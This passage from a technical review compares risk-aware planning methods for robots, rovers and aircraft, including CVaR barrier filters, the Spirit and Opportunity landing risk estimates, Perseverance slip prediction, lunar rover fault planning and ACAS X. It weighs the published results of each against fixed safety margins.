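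In these worlds, every move worked as intended and stopping was always safe, neither of which is true for a robot that slides on a slope. Jin and colleagues also point out that moving obstacles would be much harder to handle. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of up to 25 cells by the third predicted step, which is more than half of either grid.

### Barrier functions

For continuous motion, a control barrier function plays a similar role to a shield. It is a function h(x) that is positive or zero wherever the robot is safe, such as its distance from a wall. The controller must keep

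rate of change of h + α · h ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant. With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach the wall at up to 2 m/s when it is 2 metres away, but at no more than 0.5 m/s when it is half a metre away. It keeps slowing down and never hits the wall. When another program proposes a command that would break this rule, a safety filter substitutes the closest command that obeys it.

Noise makes the rate of change random, so a stochastic version requires the condition to hold with a chosen probability. Suppose the robot's speed has a Gaussian error with standard deviation 0.2 m/s, and the permitted chance of breaking the condition is 5%. At half a metre, the robot may aim for an approach speed of at most 0.5 − 1.64 × 0.2 = 0.17 m/s. If the condition must also hold for the CVaR at 5%, the limit drops to 0.5 − 2.06 × 0.2 = 0.09 m/s.

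These limits apply to one moment at a time, but another type of stochastic barrier function limits the risk over a whole run. This function, B(x), is never negative, is at least 1 in every hazard state, and rises by at most c per step on average. The chance of entering a hazard state within N steps is then at most B(start) + c · N. If B is 0.005 at the start and c is 0.0001, the risk over 100 steps is at most 1.5%. Such a function is hard to find for a realistic robot.

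### A learned barrier for moving through crowds

A fixed risk level can be too strict in a dense crowd and too loose elsewhere. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot to choose its own risk levels. At every step, a neural network proposes a command, a risk level for each nearby obstacle and an extra safety margin. A filter then finds the closest command that satisfies the CVaR barrier conditions. The filter is differentiable, meaning the training algorithm can calculate how changing any of the network's outputs would change the final command. The network therefore learns with the filter in place.

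They simulated a wheeled robot crossing a 12-metre square among 20 moving obstacles that sometimes swerved, and tested each method on 500 runs.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR barrier with a fixed risk level, no learning | 54.6% | 45.4% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 58.2% | 41.8% |
| The same, with a filter added after training | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| BarrierNet, trained with a barrier that ignores noise | 83.2% | 16.2% |
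| DiffCVaR | 97.0% | 2.6% |

Training with the filter in place clearly helped, but the comparison with reinforcement learning alone overstates the filter's contribution, because DiffCVaR also gives its network a better representation of the crowd. The robot succeeded in 80.4% of runs with that representation and no filter, and in 84.8% with the filter added but its risk level and margin fixed. Letting the network adjust the margin raised this to 92.0%, and letting it adjust the risk levels too, as in the full method, raised it to 97.0%.

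The extra safety may have slowed the robot. In that second set of tests, successful runs took 14.4 seconds with the full method and 6.4 without the filter. But the main comparison lists 6.9 seconds for what seems to be the same policy, so the size of the slowdown is unclear.

The method also worked well when the crowd differed from the one in training. With 30 obstacles, the robot reached the goal in 88.2% of runs and collided in 7.8%, while reinforcement learning alone succeeded in 42.4%.

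The formal guarantee is far weaker than these results. Wang and colleagues prove that if the total permitted risk is β per step, the chance of staying safe for K steps is at least (1 − β)ᴷ. They used β = 0.5 and steps of a tenth of a second, so the guaranteed chance of staying safe for one second is only 0.1%. A sharper version of their bound raises this to about 9%. Guaranteeing a 97% chance of safety over a seven-second run would require a β of about 0.0004, which would probably leave the robot unable to move through the crowd.

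Even that guarantee would depend on the filter finding a command that satisfies every condition. When none exists, the program relaxes the conditions and continues. The simulator also gave the robot the true probabilities of the obstacles' swerves, which a real robot would have to estimate. The robot's own commands had no random error, so the 97% doesn't show how well the method would work under action noise.

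## What tests on robots and vehicles show

Most of the results so far come from simulations in which the planner and the simulator used the same noise model. Much less evidence comes from tests in which a real robot or vehicle could be lost.

| Case | Source of noise | Hazard | Criterion | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars landings, 2004 | Approach path, air density, wind | Landing outside the system's limits | Threshold on the probability of a good landing | Operation |
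| Mars driving | Wheel slip | Getting stuck | Fixed checks, with a learned slip score as a trial addition | Operation; test rover on Earth for the learned score |
| Solar rover on the Moon | Faults that cause delays | Running out of energy | Chance constraint | Simulation |
| Off-road and underground robots | Contact with rough ground | Damage, tipping over | CVaR | Simulation and field trials |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Responses of pilots and aircraft | Mid-air collision | Expected cost with a failure penalty | Simulation and flight tests |
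| Robot among moving obstacles | Motion of the obstacles | Collision | CVaR | Simulation |

### The landings of Spirit and Opportunity

Spirit and Opportunity reached Mars in January 2004 in capsules that could not steer in the atmosphere, so navigators could move the landing point only with small engine burns before entry. One late burn changed a craft's velocity by 25 millimetres per second and moved its landing point about 54 km, according to JPL's *Mars Exploration Rover Mission Status*.

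To help decide whether another burn was worthwhile, the team estimated the chance of an "in-spec" landing, meaning one within the limits of the landing system. As Knocke, Wawrzyniak and colleagues explain in *Mars Exploration Rovers Landing Dispersion Analysis*, the calculation had three steps:

1. Simulate the entry, typically from 2,000 different starting states, with varying air density, wind and drag, and fit an ellipse that should contain 99% of the landing points.
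2. Sort the ground into a few terrain types and simulate landings on each to find how often they stay within the limits.
3. Multiply the chance of coming down on each terrain type by the chance of an in-spec landing there, and add up the results.

Spirit had about a 99% chance of landing on one of two kinds of cratered plain, where 97.6% of simulated landings were within specifications. It had at most a 1% chance of landing on rougher ground, where 89.4% were within specifications, and at most a 0.2% chance of hitting a fresh crater, which the team counted as fatal. Overall, Spirit had a 97% chance of landing within specifications. Opportunity had a 99% chance because its site was flatter.

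The thresholds of 91% and 96% mentioned earlier applied to these totals, and people weighed the result along with other factors before deciding on a burn. The two rovers were nearly identical, so the different thresholds probably reflect what was achievable at each site more than how much risk NASA would accept for each rover.

The team also used the calculation to choose where to aim, and in July 2003 it moved Spirit's target about 2 km to improve the chance of a good landing. The team allowed for burns that might stop early. A burn with both sets of thrusters sometimes moved the predicted landing point across dangerous ground, where the craft would have come down if the burn had stopped halfway. With only one set, the chance of a good landing rose throughout the burn, though the craft might end up slightly off target.

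Navigation was much more accurate than expected, but Spirit's final ellipse was 73 km long, compared with 63 km in the December forecast. A dust storm had led the team to adopt a new model of the atmosphere with larger uncertainties. The team had also allowed for errors in the models, such as winds twice as strong as predicted, by adding 5.5 km to each end of the ellipse and 2.5 km to each side. It calculated the probability with and without these margins and reported the lower figure.

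Both rovers landed safely, Spirit 10 km from its target and Opportunity 25 km. Two successes are only weak evidence that the estimates were right. If the true chances had been only 91% and 96%, there would still have been an 87% chance of both landing safely. The terrain figures were uncertain by about 2 percentage points, so Spirit's 3% risk could have been anywhere from 1% to 5%. They were also valid only if the spacecraft and its software worked as designed.

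Later missions reduced the noise itself. Curiosity steered during its entry in 2012, and its 99% ellipse was only about 7 by 20 km.

### Driving over ground that slips

People have traditionally managed most of the risk to a rover once it is on the surface. Ono and colleagues noted in 2014 that operators planned paths through rocky terrain in advance, carefully allowing for uncertainty in the rover's position. Spirit and Opportunity drove partly on direct commands and partly on their own, as Biesiadecki (2007) describes in *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers*.

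Perseverance has planned its own path for most of its journey. Its navigation program, ENav, builds a height map from pairs of camera images and searches for a path that is safe given the shape of the ground. According to *VLM-Empowered Multi-Mode System for Efficient and Safe Planetary Navigation* (2025), the rover also tracks its motion with cameras, checks how its wheels will meet the ground, and predicts slip from the slope and the rotation of its wheels. A program that examines only the shape of the ground can still rate a sandy slope and a bedrock slope at the same angle as equally safe.

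In *Learning to Drive on Mars*, Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026) try to predict wheel slip from images. The team, which includes JPL engineers, collected data from 45 km of Perseverance's driving over about 500 Martian days. They define slip as the distance between where the wheels should have taken the rover and where the cameras show it went, divided by the distance the wheels should have covered. If the wheels turn far enough to cover 10 metres but the rover advances only 6, the slip is 40%.

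Perseverance rarely slipped badly, so there were few examples of the outcome that matters most. Chiu and colleagues therefore trained their model to rank patches of ground by slip before predicting amounts. The model then estimates the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of slip for each patch. The patch's score is either the median or the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles, whichever is larger, so it penalises ground where the prediction is uncertain as well as ground where the predicted slip is high. A patch with percentiles of 5%, 10% and 60% scores 55%, while a patch with percentiles of 30%, 40% and 50% scores only 40%, although its median slip is four times as high.

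On driving data held back from training, the model had an AUROC of 0.874, meaning it had an 87.4% chance of ranking a randomly chosen bad patch as worse than a randomly chosen good one. The best competing method had an AUROC of 0.816. Chiu and colleagues also ran the model on a test rover on Earth with the same wheels and suspension as Perseverance. They combined the slip score with ENav's usual measures of tilt and roughness and left ENav's path search unchanged. The test rover's computer was too slow to run the model, so they used a separate graphics processor, which suggests the model is probably some way from being ready for a space mission.

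Better predictions should help a rover avoid sand traps, but an AUROC doesn't measure how many rovers get stuck. The training data also come only from ground that operators or ENav rated safe enough to cross. The model learns to treat the boulders and sand ripples they avoided as bad ground, and nobody knows which of those would have stopped the rover.

### A solar rover in lunar shadow

Some craters near the Moon's south pole never receive direct sunlight and may hold ice. A solar-powered rover can visit them only briefly. Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly (2024), in *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions*, simulated such a rover using terrain and sunlight maps of Cabeus Crater. In their model, a fault stops the rover once every 5 km on average and takes ten hours to fix. The chance of at least one fault in a 240-metre step is therefore 1 − e^(−0.048), or 4.7%.

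The faults do no damage, but the delay they cause can end the mission. A stopped rover uses 80 watts, so ten hours in the dark take 800 watt-hours from the battery. The battery starts with 1,000 watt-hours, and the mission counts as lost if the charge drops below 500. A fault in full shade at the starting charge would therefore end the mission.

The rover has to visit up to five science targets in order, with at most a 2% chance of failing to reach a sunny refuge with enough charge. The planner first computes a recovery policy, which gives the action most likely to get the rover to safety from any combination of place, time and battery charge. It then searches backwards from the targets for a route. At each step it adds the risk that a fault occurs there and the recovery policy fails, and it discards steps where the total risk exceeds 2%. After a fault, the rover looks for a new route to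 the remaining targets and follows the recovery policy if none is safe enough.

A planner that ignored faults produced a 53.4-hour route with a peak estimated risk of 23%. The new planner's route took 55.9 hours and was half a kilometre longer, but its peak estimated risk was 1.7%. Part of the 23% came from letting the battery run low far from sunlight, and an operator would probably have rejected that plan immediately.

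Lamarre and colleagues simulated 10,000 missions with random faults. They compared their planner with the chance-constrained dynamic programming of Ono and colleagues, which had earlier been used to choose aim points in a simulated Mars landing.

| Planner | Average targets visited | Missions lost | Time to first plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ono and colleagues | 2.79 | 0.8% | 2 hours |
| Lamarre and colleagues | 2.77 | 1.5% | 30 minutes |

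Both planners stayed within the 2% limit. The older one visited slightly more targets and lost about half as many rovers, so the new planner's advantage is its speed, which matters for larger maps.

The new planner can also exceed its 2% risk limit over a whole mission, as on the earlier round trip by the bank, because the rover may adopt a new plan with a fresh 2% allowance after a fault. The total stayed within 2% in these trials, but they used exactly the fault rate and repair time that the planner assumed. Lamarre and colleagues would like to allow for faults of different severity in future, because some faults on a real mission would take longer to fix than others.

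### Terrain risk off-road and underground

JPL engineers and their partners built STEP, a planner published in 2021, for robots that explore caves and tunnels. It estimates the risk that each patch of ground poses, based on hazards such as steps, steep slopes and loss of contact, and uses CVaR to account for errors in the map. The team tested it on wheeled and legged robots, including in a lava tube, which makes it one of the few uses of CVaR on real machines in dangerous places.

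The JPL-led Team CoSTAR developed STEP for the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The team won the urban round in 2020 and came fifth in the 2021 final. Teams scored points for finding and locating objects, which also depended on mapping, radio links and the human supervisor, so the results don't measure how many falls CVaR prevented.

More recent methods learn the risk from experience. Dong, Papalia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds*, point out that a boulder may be passable from one direction and break an axle from another. Their method, SPARTA, feeds a laser-like 3D scan of a patch of terrain to a neural network, which predicts a distribution of damage for every angle of approach. It represents the distribution with sines and cosines of the angle, so the prediction changes smoothly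 and is the same at 0 and 360 degrees. The planner can test many paths over the same patch without running the network again.

At each step, the planner adds the CVaR of the predicted damage to the cost of the path. In a detailed driving simulator, the vehicle crossed a 40-metre boulder field in 91% of attempts, compared with 73% for a baseline. Dong and colleagues also demonstrated the method on a real vehicle. The simulator comparison seems to be better evidence for predicting damage by angle than for using CVaR. Measuring the benefit of CVaR would require a comparison with a planner that uses the ordinary average of the same damage predictions.

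The model was trained on tyre deformation in the simulator as a stand-in for damage. This is sensible, because collecting real damage data would mean breaking thousands of axles. But a tyre can deform a lot without harm, and a rock can hit the underside of a vehicle without touching a tyre.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS X is probably the best-known safety system derived from an MDP. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed it for the US Federal Aviation Administration as a successor to TCAS, the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. TCAS uses hand-written rules that mainly compare the estimated time to closest approach with fixed thresholds.

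In the ACAS X model, both aircraft can manoeuvre randomly, and pilots can respond late or not at all. Its designers assign a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, which means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and small penalties to alerts and reversed instructions. Dynamic programming computes the expected penalty for each possible instruction in advance. In flight, the system looks up these values about once a second and issues the instruction with the lowest expected penalty.

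The cost assigned to a near collision is a failure penalty, and its ratio to the cost of an alert determines how cautious the system is. For example, if an alert cost 1 and a near collision cost 100, the system would alert whenever doing so lowered the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point. If the alert cost were too low, pilots would get so many warnings that they might start to ignore them, which would make the system's model of their responses wrong.

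The designers tested the logic on a very large number of simulated encounters, generated from models of recorded air traffic. In published comparisons, it produced fewer near collisions and fewer unnecessary alerts than TCAS. Flight tests followed, and the standards body RTCA published a specification for the first version in 2018. The flight tests could show that the equipment worked with real sensors and pilots, but were far too few to measure a collision rate. The simulation results are also counts of near collisions, most of which would not have been actual collisions.

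### Planning among moving obstacles

A robot can enter a doorway that looks clear just before someone blocks it. In *RCSP*, Han and Zhu (2026) built a planner for such situations. At each step, the planner considers several ways nearby obstacles might move, such as standing still, giving way or pushing ahead, and gives more weight to those that have recently predicted well. It simulates every available velocity command against futures sampled from these predictions and scores each command by its average progress minus a multiple of the CVaR of its risk. A separate filter replaces the chosen command if it would soon bring the robot too close to an obstacle.

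The planner was tested in two simulated bottlenecks, with 30 runs in each. The simulator included delays and random errors in the robot's commands.

| Planner | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Full RCSP | 100% | 0% |
| Average risk instead of CVaR, with the filter | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| CVaR without the filter | 18.3% | 46.7% |
| DWA-style planner | 0% | 100% |
| TEB-style planner | 0% | 98.3% |

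DWA and TEB, two widely used methods for steering around obstacles, failed in every run. However, Han and Zhu wrote their own simplified versions of both and designed the bottlenecks to expose short-sighted planning. Comparing CVaR with the average is more informative, and the difference there was one collision in 60 runs. The filter made a much larger difference. The full planner had no collisions in 60 runs, but its true collision rate could still be nearly 5%.

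On DynaBARN, a public benchmark that Han and Zhu did not design, the standard versions of DWA and TEB succeeded in 96.7% and 93.3% of runs, and RCSP succeeded in 80%. Success as the benchmark defines it is not enough to tell which planner was better, because RCSP finished within 45 cm of the goal in every run and DWA did so in 30%. RCSP's own monitor recorded collisions in 20% of runs, but the logs for DWA and TEB don't include this measure, so the planners can't be compared on safety.

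RCSP was also slow, taking 0.54 seconds to choose a command in the bottlenecks, compared with 0.02 seconds for the DWA-style planner. A robot moving at 1 m/s would travel about half a metre in that time. Han and Zhu propose using their method alongside existing planners. When they added only the filter to a standard navigation program in another simulator, collisions fell from 46.7% to 3.3% of runs. This result supports adding a simple run-time guard, similar in purpose to a shield, to an existing planner, but the test involved no CVaR planning.

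### Why engineers still use fixed margins

In *A Risk-Aware Architecture for Resilient Spacecraft Operations*, McGhan, Murray and colleagues write that spacecraft in 2015 relied on duplicate hardware, shielding, hundreds of preprogrammed reflexes and large technical margins for protection. They argue that these measures add weight, complexity and power use, and do little against an environment that nobody fully understands. They propose an onboard planner that divides a permitted amount of risk among its goals, and they demonstrated it on two simulated robots.

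Fixed rules have advantages, however. A rule against slopes above 20 degrees needs no estimate of how often rovers tip over. It takes almost no computing time, and an engineer can test it by placing the rover in front of a 19-degree slope and then a 21-degree one. After an accident, investigators can check whether the rover obeyed it. McGhan and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate planning slows a rover down and suggest simpler, pre-tested behaviour for easy ground. Chiu and colleagues write that methods based on the shape of the ground provide important safety guarantees and suit places where training data are scarce.

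Risk-aware systems therefore tend to keep some fixed rules. Lamarre and colleagues exclude slopes above 20 degrees before their planner uses any probabilities, and the Mars landing team added fixed distances to a carefully calculated ellipse.

A fixed margin will be too large for some drives and too small for others. Suppose the lunar rover entered the shade only with enough charge to survive three faults, or 2,400 watt-hours more than it needs for the drive. On a 5 km drive in the dark, the chance of four or more faults is 1.9%, so this rule would just meet a 2% limit. On a 1 km drive, the chance is only 0.006%. A reserve for one fault would keep the risk there at 1.8%, so the rule would tie up 1,600 watt-hours for little benefit. On a 10 km drive, the chance is 14%, far above the limit.

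A planner that calculates the risk of each drive can avoid both errors if the fault rate it uses is accurate. An engineer could also improve the simple rule by making the reserve depend on the distance, which would give much of the benefit without a new planner. Lamarre and colleagues did not test such a rule, so their results don't show how much better their planner would perform.

A fair test would adjust the fixed rule until both systems were equally productive, then compare their losses. It would also need many runs, roughly 4,700 with each system to reliably detect that a planner halves a 1% failure rate. The tests of ACAS X come closest to this standard, because its designers could compare its alerts and near collisions with those of TCAS over enough simulated encounters to see a difference. For robots on rough ground, none of the comparisons described here tested a risk-aware planner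 against a well-tuned fixed margin on real hardware.
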